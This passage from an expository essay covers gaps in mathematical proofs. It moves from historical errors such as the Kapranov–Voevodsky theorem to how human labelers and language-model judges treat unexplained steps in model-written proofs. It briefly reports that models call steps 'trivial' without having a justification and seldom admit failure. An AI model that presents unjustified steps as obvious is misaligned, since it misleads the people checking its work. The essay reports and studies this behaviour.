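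Homotopy theory studies shapes that can be stretched and bent. An *∞-groupoid* records the points of a shape, the paths between points, the deformations of one path into another, the deformations between those, and so on. Laws such as associativity hold exactly in a *strict* ∞-groupoid, but need only hold up to a further deformation in a *weak* one. In 1991 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a theorem that strict ∞-groupoids can represent every shape for the purposes of homotopy theory. They required each path or deformation to have an inverse only up to a further deformation.

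Carlos Simpson, in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, gave a counterexample in 1998, the surface of an ordinary sphere. The argument begins with two deformations, a and b, that start and end with the path that stays at one point. One can perform them one after the other, written a · b, or side by side, written a ∘ b. Let e be the deformation that changes nothing. In a strict ∞-groupoid the two operations satisfy the *interchange rule*

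(a ∘ b) · (c ∘ d) = (a · c) ∘ (b · d),

which means that a two-by-two grid of deformations gives the same result read by rows or by columns. Since e changes nothing under either operation,

a · b = (a ∘ e) · (e ∘ b) = (a · e) ∘ (e · b) = a ∘ b,

a · b = (e ∘ a) · (b ∘ e) = (e · b) ∘ (a · e) = b ∘ a.

So a ∘ b and b ∘ a are exactly equal. On a sphere, sliding a past b also changes a ∘ b into b ∘ a, but the sliding is itself a deformation one dimension higher, and it carries information about the sphere. A strict ∞-groupoid cannot encode that information, because a ∘ b and b ∘ a are already equal in it. Simpson proved that strict ∞-groupoids therefore cannot model the sphere.

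Simpson acknowledged that the phenomenon was well known. Ronald Brown and Philip Higgins had already shown that strict groupoids cannot represent every shape if every inverse is exact, but Kapranov and Voevodsky had pointed out in their paper that they did not require exact inverses. Clemens Berger later proved a result that allowed weak inverses, but it assumed a standard way of turning groupoids into spaces, and Kapranov and Voevodsky had used a different one. Simpson contributed an argument that covered any reasonable way of turning groupoids into spaces.

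Simpson proved that if two propositions in the 1991 paper by Kapranov and Voevodsky are true, then the paper's main conclusion about three-dimensional structure is false, but this still did not locate the error. *Weak identity arrows in higher categories* later stated that either Simpson's paper or the 1991 paper contained an error. By contrast, *On homotopy types modelized by strict ∞-groupoids* (2012) treats Simpson's result as proved. Until the autumn of 2013, Voevodsky believed that the 1991 theorem was right.

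Simon Henry identified the probable location of the error later still, in *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017). The theorem relies on *pasting diagrams*, which show how to combine many arrows into one. Kapranov and Voevodsky used a class of these diagrams that may not contain loops. Henry points out that their proof of Lemma 3.4 seems to assume, without stating it, that joining two diagrams in this class gives another one. This is false, because joining two diagrams can create a loop that neither had. In a simple comparison, one diagram has an arrow from p to q and the other has an arrow from q to p. Henry's counterexample creates a loop by joining three-dimensional diagrams that share a face.

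Henry says only that this might be one of the problems with the proof. He also finds a more elementary fault in the same lemma, which needs a single cell to represent two arrows placed end to end, although the construction supplies no such cell. That fault seems easy to fix, but he thinks fixing it would probably expose the deeper problem with joining diagrams. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications*, an annotated list of Voevodsky's work, also places the error "probably" in Lemma 3.4. About 26 years after publication, experts had identified the likely unstated lemma but still hedged about it.

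The same paper leaves the proof of Proposition 1.6, which compares two definitions of a strict groupoid, to the reader. The proposition is true, and Simpson proved it as part of a larger theorem whose proof runs to several pages. A referee who checked only the steps marked as omitted would have spent a long time confirming this one and missed the error.

The theorem could not be proved as stated. Since the calculation above depends on e being an exact identity, Simpson suggested keeping strict associativity and dropping exact identities. In *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture* (2018), Henry divided this suggestion into a general form and a "regular" form, which allows only diagrams shaped like balls and is easier to prove. According to the Institute for Advanced Study, Henry carries through Kapranov and Voevodsky's approach.

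### Voevodsky's diagnosis

Voevodsky (2014), in *Univalent Foundations*, a lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study, gave two reasons why the false theorem had lasted. First, Simpson could not say where the mistake was, so nobody knew which paper was wrong. Second, Kapranov and Voevodsky both had strong reputations by 1998. Other mathematicians doubted the theorem and stopped using it, but none came forward to challenge its authors. Kapranov and Voevodsky had also considered a similar objection themselves and had convinced each other that it did not apply.

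His more general diagnosis came from another of his errors. In 1992–93 he wrote a paper that became important in the study of motivic cohomology, a way of attaching algebraic invariants to the solution sets of polynomial equations. From 1993 several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it, but none noticed a mistake in the proof of a key lemma. Voevodsky found it in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. The lemma could not be salvaged as stated, but a weaker and more complicated version was enough for every application. The correction appeared in 2006.

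Voevodsky concluded that a technical argument is "hardly ever checked in detail" if its author is trusted, it is hard to check, and it resembles arguments known to be correct. Referees likewise told Greiffenhagen that they read plausible steps quickly. But Voevodsky's conclusion rests on his own experience, and trust played a different role in each of the two errors. Readers of the motivic paper used a result they trusted, while many readers of the 1991 paper distrusted its theorem and avoided it, which protected later work but left the error in place for the next reader.

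The same lecture describes how much work it can take to fill a single gap. In 1986 Spencer Bloch published a paper that helped to found the subject. Andrei Suslin (not the Suslin who corrected Lebesgue) soon found a mistake in the proof of its first lemma, which left almost all of the paper's claims without support. The new proof replaced one paragraph with 30 pages and did not become public until 1993. Mathematicians took many more years to accept it.

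Philosophers have drawn different lessons from such cases. Barton's *Mathematical Gettier Cases and Their Implications* (2023) argues that people who used the motivic paper before 1999 had a justified true belief in its main results but did not know them, because it was luck that a correct lemma could replace the false one. De Toffoli's *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* (2020) uses the term *simil-proof* for an argument that looks like a proof to the relevant experts, whether or not it is one. It holds that the main function of mathematical justification is to ensure that the community can correct its errors. Both of Voevodsky's errors were eventually found, but experts used the motivic paper for six years without finding its error, which came to light only during a course of lectures where a listener checked every step.

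### A disputed step without a counterexample

After visiting Shinichi Mochizuki in Kyoto in March 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix argued that Corollary 3.12 in his proof of the abc conjecture does not follow from what comes before it. The whole proof depends on this corollary. His argument compares many copies of the same mathematical objects. Scholze and Stix held that the corollary's inequality loses its content once one keeps careful track of how the copies correspond. Mochizuki replied that they had treated some copies as identical when the theory has to keep them apart, and so had refuted their own simplified version of the argument.

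A journal published the papers in 2021, but that did not settle the matter. A counterexample like Simpson's can show that a theorem is false without showing where the proof fails, while an objection like Scholze and Stix's identifies where the proof fails but leaves open whether the theorem is true and whether another argument could fill the gap. Either way, the author can answer that the critic has misunderstood, and a third party has to do a lot of work to find out who is right.

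Over the decades, mathematicians published several incomplete proofs of the Jacobian conjecture, and others found gaps in many of them. The 2026 counterexample shows that any purported proof for three or more dimensions must contain a gap that nobody can fill, even if nobody has located it.

### Heegner's rejected proof

Checkers can also err by rejecting a sound argument. In 1952 Kurt Heegner published a solution to a problem that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss. The problem concerns number systems like the numbers a + b√−5, with the square root of some other negative number in place of √−5. Most of these systems lack unique factorization, as the one with √−5 does. Heegner's result implies that exactly nine have it, the last being the one built from √−163. (In some of the nine, a and b may also both be halves of odd numbers.)

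Other mathematicians did not accept Heegner's proof because it had a gap. Alan Baker and Harold Stark gave the first complete proofs to be accepted, in about 1967. In 1969 Stark showed how to fill the gap in Heegner's paper, which turned out to be minor.

Mathematicians wrongly rejected Heegner's proof for 17 years, although the missing argument existed. This hurt Heegner, who died in 1965, before anyone had vindicated the proof.

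Mathematicians treated Lebesgue and Heegner very differently for gaps that look similar to an outsider. Lebesgue was already famous and Heegner was not a professional mathematician, which would fit the surveys' findings about authors' names, but two cases are too few to show that reputation made the difference.

### Gaps that proof assistants exposed

After finding his motivic error, Voevodsky decided that the only lasting remedy was to have computers check proofs, but around 2000 he could not find a practical proof assistant. Carlos Simpson, who had constructed the counterexample, was one of the few mathematicians then working to change that. By 2014 Voevodsky was doing his own mathematics with a proof assistant and no longer had to worry constantly about mistakes.

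Sébastien Gouëzel found a gap in a 2013 proof by Vladimir Shchur while formalizing results about hyperbolic spaces, in which shortest paths spread apart very quickly. The *Morse lemma* for such spaces says that a path that is only roughly as short as possible stays near the true shortest path. Shchur's theorem gave the best possible estimate, up to a constant factor, of how near it stays. The theorem was true, and Gouëzel and Shchur published a corrected, computer-checked proof in 2019.

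In 2024, Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández found another gap while formalizing the theory of *divided powers* for the project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Divided powers stand in for expressions like xⁿ/n! in systems where one cannot divide by n!. The proof of one lemma in the paper they were following, published by Norbert Roby in the 1960s, did not work. Specialists did not doubt the results, because they had been used in a large theory for decades, and the project could rely on a repaired argument.

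The main result survived in both examples, partly because of what people choose to formalize. Formalizing a theorem can take months, so people usually pick theorems they already believe and expect others to need. The gaps they find therefore tend to be fillable. A formalizer who gets stuck may also switch to a different proof, and may then never report the gap in the original.

### Which missing claims were false

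The next table compares the main cases. The third column is about the claim in the gap, and the fourth is about the result the author drew from that claim.

| Work | What the author left out or assumed | Was it true? | Was the result true? | Time until someone found the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamé, 1847 | Factorization is unique in the systems used | Not in all of them | Yes, but its proof came in the 1990s by other means | Same day |
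| Lebesgue, 1905 | Projection preserves nested intersections | No | Yes | 11 years |
| Gödel, 1933 | The method also works with equality | No | The added remark was false | About 30 years |
| Heegner, 1952 | A minor part of the argument | Yes | Yes | The gap was known; filling it took 17 years |
| Bloch, 1986 | The content of 30 pages, in one paragraph | Yes, by a different argument | Most claims recovered | Soon after publication |
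| Kapranov and Voevodsky, 1991 | Probably that loop-free diagrams can be joined | No | No | 7 years for a counterexample, about 26 for a likely location |

A result was sometimes true even though its proof used a false lemma. This was the case for Lamé's and Lebesgue's theorems and for the main results of Voevodsky's motivic paper. Because Lebesgue's theorem was true, the error could be found only by reading the proof closely, as Suslin did.

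The length of an omission was also a poor guide to its consequences or to the work needed to repair it. Lebesgue's error was one clause long, but replacing it took a new branch of set theory. Kapranov and Voevodsky's omitted proof of Proposition 1.6 took a few pages to write out. Heegner's gap needed only a modest repair, but it kept his paper from being accepted.

Each false claim is also a rule that works in a familiar setting but fails in the one where the author used it. Unique factorization holds for whole numbers. Nested intersections cause no trouble for finite sequences, or for closed and bounded sets. Gödel's method works without equality, and many loop-free diagrams can be joined without forming a loop. Such a rule feels obvious because it usually works on the familiar examples someone would test first.

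Proving the theorem again is a better test, but a second author may carry over the same rule. In 1933 Wilhelm Grunwald published a theorem about extensions of number systems, and George Whaples later published another proof of it. Both proofs were wrong, because the theorem itself was false. Shianghao Wang found a counterexample in 1948. It shows the failure of an attractive rule, that a number is an nth power if it looks like one from the viewpoint of almost every prime. Take n = 8 and the number 16, which is not an eighth power, since 1⁸ = 1 and 2⁸ = 256. The expression x⁸ − 16 factors as

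(x² − 2)(x² + 2)((x − 1)² + 1)((x + 1)² + 1).

For any odd prime p, at least one of 2, −2 and −1 leaves the same remainder as a square on division by p, because if neither 2 nor −1 does, their product −2 must. One of the four factors of x⁸ − 16 is then divisible by p for some x, so some eighth power leaves the same remainder as 16. Only the prime 2 reveals that 16 is not an eighth power, through remainders on division by higher powers of 2. The prime 2 also caused a gap in the proof of a theorem that Igor Shafarevich published in 1954. He fixed the gap in 1989.

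### Why lists of errors do not give an error rate

Dividing the number of known errors by the number of papers gives only the share of papers in which somebody has found an error. Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be* counts two errors in about 60 papers by Voevodsky, or about 3%. One of the two was found because Deligne checked a course of lectures line by line, and most papers are never read that closely.

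An error is more likely to be found in a famous theorem, which many people study, than in a paper that nobody uses, where it may last indefinitely. Once found, errors in famous theorems are also more likely to be included in lists of published errors. Errors that referees catch before publication rarely become public, so these lists provide little evidence of how often refereeing works.

Counts of known errors also miss more of the errors in recent papers, because readers have had less time to find them. Suppose, using an invented figure, that readers find half of all errors within 20 years and that each undiscovered error has the same chance of being found every year. Five years after publication, readers would have found only about 16% of the errors. Recent papers would look much more reliable than old ones even if authors had not become more careful.

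A false theorem eventually conflicts with other mathematics, as Kapranov and Voevodsky's did with the sphere, but a false lemma used to prove a true theorem may never do so. Lists of detected errors therefore overstate the share of errors that make the final result false, and they are not evidence that unnoticed gaps are usually harmless.

Having two people check the same papers separately makes it possible to estimate how many errors readers have missed. Suppose one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 4 in common. The second checker found 4 of the first checker's 12, which suggests a detection rate of one third and a total of about 30 errors, although the two found only 18 between them. The calculation assumes that each checker's chance of noticing an error does not depend on whether the other noticed it. Mathematicians with the same training tend to notice the same errors, which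 makes the estimate too low. With 8 errors in common, for example, it falls to 15. An error in a step that everyone trained in the field finds obvious may be missing from the estimate entirely.

A better estimate starts from a fixed set of proofs, chosen without regard to whether anyone suspects them, and checks every step. The formalization of Euclid mentioned earlier comes close, with 17 gaps in a book of 37 propositions. That rate is high, but it concerns one ancient book whose theorems are true. The classification of 656 preprints described earlier also has a known total and covers current research, but it can include only the errors that the checking process could find, and preprints are not published papers.

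Even a well-designed survey would not give one error rate that fits all of mathematics. De Toffoli notes that an argument that looks like a proof is more likely to be one if it is simple and has been closely checked. An average over short, heavily used proofs and long, neglected ones would describe neither group well.

Lists of errors also leave out almost all cases where checkers rejected a sound proof. Mathematicians have a reason to record a mistake in a published theorem, but few have any reason to return to a rejected proof once its author has given up or somebody else has proved the result. Heegner's case is known because Stark, who already had his own proof, went back to look at the gap.

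## How labelers are told to treat unexplained steps

Unlike a referee, who can write to the author, a labeler marking a language model's solution usually has nobody to ask about an unclear step. Labelers also often have only minutes for work that a referee could spend hours on. The people running a labeling project therefore have to decide in advance how labelers should treat a step that may be right but comes without a reason. Projects have set different rules, so the same step can pass in one dataset and fail in another.

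### A thirty-second limit

PRM800K (2023) is the set of step labels used to train the reward model in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. A version of GPT-4 wrote the labeled solutions to problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Current models solve such problems easily, but later projects had to make the same choice about how to treat unexplained steps, and some chose differently.

Labelers rated each step positive, neutral or negative. Lightman and colleagues define a neutral step as one that is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contains only computations a reader can easily verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative.

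The full instructions are in the dataset's repository, OpenAI's *PRM800K*. According to xlinker1's transcription of the file for the project's main phase, a good step should take no more than about 30 seconds to verify, or longer if the labeler is rusty in that area. Labelers may use a calculator for simple arithmetic and may look up a theorem if a quick search finds it. If they feel they need pencil and paper, they should mark the step as bad because the model did not explain it well enough.

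A labeler who follows this rule never has to work out a difficult missing argument, because the omission counts against the model. The rule also makes sense for training. The reward model scores a solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step is correct, so a single estimate of 0.5 halves the score. If labelers consistently mark unexplained steps as bad, a solution that explains those steps should outscore one that does not. However, a negative label can then mean either that a step is false or that it is just too terse.

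A weakness of the rule is that labelers can often verify that a statement is correct without knowing why it follows from the earlier steps. In the proof that √p is irrational, a mathematics student reads "so p divides n", recognizes it as true and moves on within a second or two. A false step can pass just as quickly if it looks familiar, as many of the published errors described above did to their authors, because the time limit only catches steps that look hard.

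How much someone can verify in 30 seconds also depends on their mathematical training. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision* (2023), a talk about the project, Hunter Lightman recalled that OpenAI found many mathematics and physics PhD students who wanted a job similar to a teaching assistantship but with slightly better pay. They can do steps in their heads that a high-school student would need to work out on paper, so a reward model trained on their labels learns what a PhD student considers well enough explained. Lightman thought process supervision suited proofs because it doesn't need a final answer, but he expected labelers for harder mathematics to be expensive and hard to find.

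The repository includes one labeled solution in full. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, and the model's third step is 200,000 = 2⁵ · 10⁴ = 2⁹ · 5⁴. The labeler correctly marked this negative, since 2⁵ · 10⁴ is 320,000. The labeler also rated four alternative third steps, one of which relied on the claim that "every factorial is a multiple of every number less than or equal to it". Taken literally, this is false, because 3! = 6 is not a multiple of 4. The claim is true if "it" means the number whose factorial is taken, so that 20! is a multiple of every number up to 20. The labeler rated the step neutral, a rating meant only for correct steps, and so presumably read the claim the second way. One example cannot show how common this is, but it illustrates how a labeler can repair a step while reading it, without the repair appearing in the label.

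### What labelers knew about the answer

The PRM800K labelers saw each problem's final answer but no worked solution. Lightman and colleagues withheld worked solutions to avoid biasing labelers towards one approach, and gave them the answer because it can help labelers resolve their own misunderstandings. Without a worked solution to consult, labelers had to work out any missing argument quickly themselves or mark the step as bad.

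Knowing the answer could make a labeler more lenient or stricter. If a solution reaches the right number, the labeler has some reason to trust a terse step, because a wrong value in the middle of a calculation usually makes the final answer wrong. If the number is wrong, the labeler knows there is a mistake somewhere and will probably read more suspiciously. But in the main phase labelers stopped at the first step they marked negative, so someone who had already spotted a blunder in step nine might let an unexplained step four pass in order to mark the blunder.

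Only 14.2% of the labeled solutions had correct answers, because Lightman and colleagues chose wrong solutions that their current reward model rated highly. Any extra trust that right answers inspired could therefore affect only about one solution in seven. Lightman and colleagues do not report a comparison with labelers who could not see the answer, so the size of either effect is unknown.

For a proof, reaching the right ending is much weaker evidence that the reasoning is correct. The last line is the theorem given in the problem, so a bad proof can end with it as easily as a good one.

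OpenAI also screened its labelers, admitting only those who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 questions, and later mixed further test questions into the work. These checks identify labelers who miss faults that the researchers saw, but they don't reveal gaps that the researchers also accepted. Labelers could flag a step they did not know how to label, though they rarely did. They could also give up on a problem that was taking too long.

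An earlier paper, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), used a more forgiving rule. Labelers were given a reference solution to each grade-school problem and asked to mark the first step with a "major mistake", defined as an incorrect statement or a step the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. A true but unexplained step is neither, so it passes however hard it is to justify. That hardly matters in grade-school arithmetic, but in research mathematics the one-step "proof" of the prime number theorem would contain no major mistake under this definition.

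### Steps that a model calls trivial

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov et al., 2025) contains verdicts on whole proofs instead of single steps. Six language models wrote 5,062 proofs for 1,010 competition problems, and 13 judges marked each proof correct or incorrect over four weeks. The judges had either competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it.

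The judges' guide, INSAIT's *How to Use the Grading Tool*, allows small omissions. A proof counts as correct if it would earn at least five of the seven points available in a competition, and it loses only one point for skipping a step that follows without much reasoning or work. But a proof is incorrect if it calls a step trivial when the reason is not immediately obvious, or if it leaves out long algebraic calculations, even when it outlines the method. The guide is stricter about omitted algebra than *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, whose model judge ignores such omissions if the algebra is routine.

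INSAIT justifies the rule about trivial steps by saying that if a model calls a step trivial, the judge should assume the model does not know how to derive it. The models had instructions not to skip steps or call them trivial, and to admit when they did not know how to prove something.

A referee would be unreasonable to assume this about a respected colleague. In the earlier calculation, the referee began with a 98% chance that a reliable author's omitted argument existed and worked. The judges of the Open Proof Corpus have to act as if that chance were zero whenever a model wrongly calls a step trivial. The models' behaviour partly supports this distrust. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions stated that the model could not solve the problem, and all but five of those came from o3. Since the other models' solutions almost never included such a statement, the word "trivially"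 in one of their proofs was poor evidence that there was an argument behind the step.

Like the 30-second limit, this assumption saves the judge from having to fill the gap. It also has the same weakness. It applies only when the judge does not find the step immediately obvious, so the judge has no reason to apply it to a false step that looks obvious.

Judges could also declare a solution out of their depth, and another judge would then grade it. They could mark a grade as uncertain, or decline to grade a solution that was too long and tedious. In the guide's examples, a judge is out of their depth if they would need to study an unfamiliar topic for a long time, but not if they just have not looked up a well-known theorem. Judges have good reason to mark a grade as uncertain when a mistake is borderline, but not when they skipped part of the proof. Fewer than 3% of the proofs have an uncertain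 grade. These options do not help when a judge wrongly believes they could fill a gap, because the judge has to realize that they do not understand something.

### Filling the gap or rating its seriousness

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave more of the work to the labelers. Fifty-two labelers checked 1,860 steps in 200 model-written solutions to olympiad-level problems. When a model wrote that a second case followed by a similar argument, the labeler had to check that the earlier argument's assumptions held in the new case and that its reasoning carried over. The step counted as correct if the missing argument worked, even though the model had not written it out. An "unfounded logical leap" still counted as incorrect, so labelers had to decide which omissions to fill in and which to reject.

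Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing one took 63. Annotators had reference solutions and could use the internet, mathematical software and language models. Solutions averaged 9.3 steps, so grading took nearly ten minutes per step, about 20 times the PRM800K limit. The stricter rule accounts for only part of the difference, because the problems were also harder and the steps often longer.

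One decision about a gap can also affect many labels. Pandit and colleagues count any step that relies on an incorrect step as incorrect, even if its own reasoning is sound. Suppose a solution has nine steps, the second has a gap, and all the later ones depend on it. If the annotator wrongly passes the second step, they may also pass the seven later ones, which would make eight labels wrong.

An omitted case raises a different problem because there may be no incorrect written step to mark. The PRM800K instructions use the example of x² + x = 0. A model factors the left side as x(x + 1), writes that one can divide by x if x is not 0, and concludes that x = −1. Each step before the answer is acceptable because it contains nothing false. The labeler should mark the answer as bad because the model never dealt with x = 0. Pandit and colleagues likewise assign the error to the proof's conclusion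 when the argument misses a case.

The *Hard2Verify* annotators had to document every error they found, but the guidelines do not tell them to write out the argument that makes a vague step acceptable. A "correct" label therefore looks the same whether the annotator worked through an omitted second case or assumed it was like the first.

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts rate how serious each omission was in 888 model-written proofs. A small omitted justification is a *recoverable* error if someone can add it without changing the proof's main strategy. An unjustified implication that is essential to the argument is a *fatal* error. Experts treat plausible but unsupported claims conservatively and refer uncertain cases for discussion.

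One of these proofs was meant to show that the circle is the shortest smooth closed curve around a given area. The model wrote that a shortest curve must have constant curvature, which makes it a circle, and concluded that the circle is shortest. The expert marked this as a fatal error because the proof didn't show that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest whole number, since every whole number n above 1 is smaller than n², so only 1 could be the largest. That conclusion is false because there is no largest whole number. A shortest curve does exist, but the proof needs an argument for that.

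The two categories can overlap, because a step can be essential and still easy to justify. The sentence with "clearly" in the opening proof about primes is both, so an expert could reasonably call the omission either recoverable or fatal. Kong and colleagues count a proof as correct only if it has neither kind of error, so one small omission makes a proof incorrect when they score model judges.

The table below applies each project's rule to that sentence, which states without giving a reason that N has a prime factor that leaves remainder 3.

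| Project | What labelers do with an unexplained step | Verdict on the "clearly" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Pass it unless it is false or the model would have to undo it | Passes |
| PRM800K | Mark it as bad if verifying it takes pencil and paper | Passes if the labeler can see the reason mentally |
| Open Proof Corpus | Fail the proof if it wrongly calls a step trivial | Depends on what the judge finds obvious |
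| *Hard2Verify* | Verify an appeal to a similar argument, and reject an unfounded leap | Depends on whether the annotator calls it a leap |
| *AdvancedMathBench* | Record it as recoverable or fatal | An error, but its seriousness is debatable |

Under every rule, a labeler should reject the false version of the sentence, about remainder 1, but will do so only if they notice that it is false. A labeler who tests it on a list containing only the prime 13 gets N = 4 × 13 + 1 = 53. This is prime and leaves remainder 1, so the claim seems to hold, although the earlier counterexample with 5 refutes it. The projects' rules differ mainly in how they treat true steps without explanations, and all of them rely on the labeler to suspect false steps that look true.

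### What agreement between judges can show

Two judges separately graded about 10% of the proofs in the Open Proof Corpus and agreed on 90.4% of them (±2.6 percentage points). The project's coordinator reviewed the disagreements. Most arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so clearer instructions could not have prevented them.

Dekoninck and colleagues use the agreement rate to estimate how often a judge is wrong. Suppose each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

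0.904 = (1 − p)² + p².

This gives p ≈ 0.05, an error rate of about 5%. Allowing for the margin of error in the agreement rate, the estimate ranges only from 3.6% to 6.5%.

The assumption of independence matters much more. Suppose that 8% of the proofs contain a gap that every judge wrongly passes, and that on the other 92% the judges err independently with probability q. Then

0.904 = 0.08 + 0.92[(1 − q)² + q²],

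which gives q ≈ 0.055. Each judge's total error rate is 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.055, or about 13%. The judges agree exactly as often as before, but each is wrong more than twice as often.

The judges disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happened on 9.6% of the proofs. If they are equally reliable, each was the only one wrong on 4.8%. A judge's error rate is therefore 4.8% plus the share of proofs that both judges got wrong. The agreement rate does not show how large that share is, because the judges also agree when both are wrong.

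The 5% estimate also combines false acceptances with false rejections. If most disagreements came from overlooked errors, false acceptances were probably the more common mistake. Suppose they were the only mistake, and let f be the share of proofs that are flawed and m the chance that a judge misses the flaw. The judges marked about 57% of the corpus as incorrect, so f(1 − m) = 0.57. They disagreed on 9.6% of the double-graded proofs, so 2fm(1 − m) = 0.096. Dividing the second equation by the first gives 2m ≈ 0.168, so m is about 8%. On this rough estimate, each judge would pass about one flawed proof in twelve, even if their errors were independent.

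The judges' errors were probably not fully independent. The judges had similar training in competition mathematics and saw the same reference solution when one was available. After the first several hundred proofs, they also saw a summary of possible problems with each proof, written by the model o4-mini. The model's instructions were to highlight every step that a proof called trivial or obvious, but to list no more than four issues. These summaries help judges find gaps marked by such words, but could also draw their attention away from unmarked gaps.

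To test whether the summaries had biased the judges, Dekoninck and colleagues compared how often the judges' verdicts matched o4-mini's before and after introducing the summaries. The rate did not change significantly, which suggests that judges did not simply adopt the model's opinion. However, two judges with the same list of issues could still both overlook a step that was not on it.

Selecting labelers by agreement can make the problem worse. Uesato and colleagues removed labels from people who often disagreed with others and dropped ambiguous problems, which together cut about 20% of their data. Filtering by agreement probably removed many careless labels, but it would also remove a labeler who regularly questioned steps that everyone else accepted.

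### Whether labelers pass steps they could not justify

The overlooked errors in the Open Proof Corpus are the most direct evidence. Two judges graded roughly 500 of the proofs and disagreed on about 50, usually because one had missed an error. When the error was a false step, that judge had accepted something nobody could have justified. But some of the errors may not have been gaps, and the verdicts don't show whether the judge tried to justify the step, found a faulty argument for it, or accepted it without checking.

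Labelers may be more likely to miss errors in convincing solutions. Lightman and colleagues gave PRM800K labelers many wrong solutions that the reward model had rated highly, though these might not have seemed convincing to a person. The experts who labeled proofs for *AdvancedMathBench* could see model-written assessments of each proof, including guesses about where the first error was. Kong and colleagues told them not to trust these assessments by default, but the assessments could still have influenced them.

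People can also resist a persuasive argument. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which compares human and model grading of university-level proofs, includes an algebra problem that asks for a proof of a false statement. Some models claimed to prove it by asserting that polynomials in two variables x and y form a principal ideal domain. In a principal ideal domain, if two elements have only trivial common factors, some combination of them equals 1, as with λp + μa = 1 in the proof of Euclid's lemma. This is true of polynomials in one variable but fails in two, because x and y have only constants as common factors, yet every combination λx + μy is 0 when x and y are both 0, so none equals 1. Human graders gave these proofs zero and pointed out that the statement was false, while nearly every leading model judge gave 0.9 out of 1. The graders' task was easier than finding a false lemma in the proof of a true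 theorem, since the conclusion was wrong.

The familiar task closest to labeling is marking students' proofs, and the Open Proof Corpus uses a similar standard. An examiner may deduct points for a true step justified only by "clearly", because the student has not shown that they know the reason. But an examiner usually knows how to solve the problem and wants to find out whether the student does. A labeler may face an argument that nobody has checked before, and a reference solution may not help with a gap in that argument if the model took a different route.

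None of these labeling projects reports asking labelers to write out the missing argument for a step they had accepted. PRM800K records ratings and the time spent on each solution, and the Open Proof Corpus records verdicts and short justifications. Neither dataset reliably shows whether a labeler quickly found the argument or took the step on trust.

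## Language models as checkers of incomplete proofs

A model judge usually writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so researchers can often see how it handled a gap. They can also change its instructions and have it check the same proof again with no memory of the first attempt, which is impossible with a human referee. Much of the research on model judges therefore compares instructions, including rules for handling unexplained steps.

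### Instructions for handling gaps

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes a solution, then repeatedly checks and revises it. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5). Its checking instructions divide faults into two kinds. A *critical error* breaks the chain of reasoning, such as concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D, which is false when A = 3, B = 2, C = 5 and D = 1. A *justification gap* is a step whose conclusion may be right but whose argument is incomplete, such as swapping a limit and an integral without giving a reason.

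After a critical error, the judge skips every step that relies on the error but still checks the independent parts of the proof. At a justification gap, it reports the gap, assumes the conclusion is true and continues. It must not fill the gap itself. This rule prevents it from crediting the author with an argument that isn't there, but also means it can't find out whether the argument exists. Huang and Yang acknowledge that a minor gap may just be a concise argument, and that their judge sometimes reports gaps that mathematicians would not count as gaps. These reports do little harm in their system because the model that wrote the solution can add the missing lines.

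Barkallah and colleagues propose a method called *pseudo-formalization*, in which a model first rewrites the proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. A judge then checks each module separately and sorts the faults into three classes. A *genuine gap* is a missing argument that would take substantial new work to supply. An *acceptable omission* is a correct step whose argument is either obvious to an expert or too routine to spell out. A *local repair* is a step with a wrong justification that a small amount of work would correct.

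The table applies both schemes to the step "p divides n², so p divides n" from the proof that √p is irrational.

| Version of the step | Huang and Yang | Barkallah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, no reason given | Justification gap | Acceptable omission |
| Whole numbers, with the reason "a number that divides a product divides one of the factors" | Critical error, because 6 divides 2 × 3 but neither factor | Local repair: change "a number" to "a prime" |
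| Numbers of the form a + b√−5, with p = 2 and no reason given | Critical error if the judge finds the counterexample 1 + √−5, otherwise justification gap | Genuine gap, unless the judge mistakes the step for a standard fact |

The schemes differ most when the author gives a false reason. Huang and Yang's judge has to treat it as invalidating the proof, although changing one word would fix it. The step about numbers a + b√−5 is more dangerous because it is false but looks true. A judge that follows Huang and Yang's instructions will report the missing reason even if it does not suspect the step, but it will also report the harmless version about whole numbers. Under the other scheme, the harmless version passes, but so does the false version if the judge wrongly finds it obvious.

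A model can also fill a gap by accident when it rewrites a proof. Barkallah and colleagues therefore instruct the model not to fix the proof silently, and they use further calls to the model to compare each module with the original. A final call, the *calibrator*, decides which reported faults matter. It should ignore harmless terseness but still count a genuine gap that the rewrite filled. When Barkallah and colleagues made the calibrator accept every reported fault, the results were worse than those of an ordinary judge reading the whole proof at once, so many of the objections to single modules must have been mistaken or trivial.

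Modules help when a proof uses an earlier result in a stronger form than was proved. In one olympiad solution, the author had shown only that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this as if all nonzero members of S had the same sign, which is false for a set such as {1, −2}. The judge caught the error because the module included the exact statement of the earlier result next to the argument that used it.

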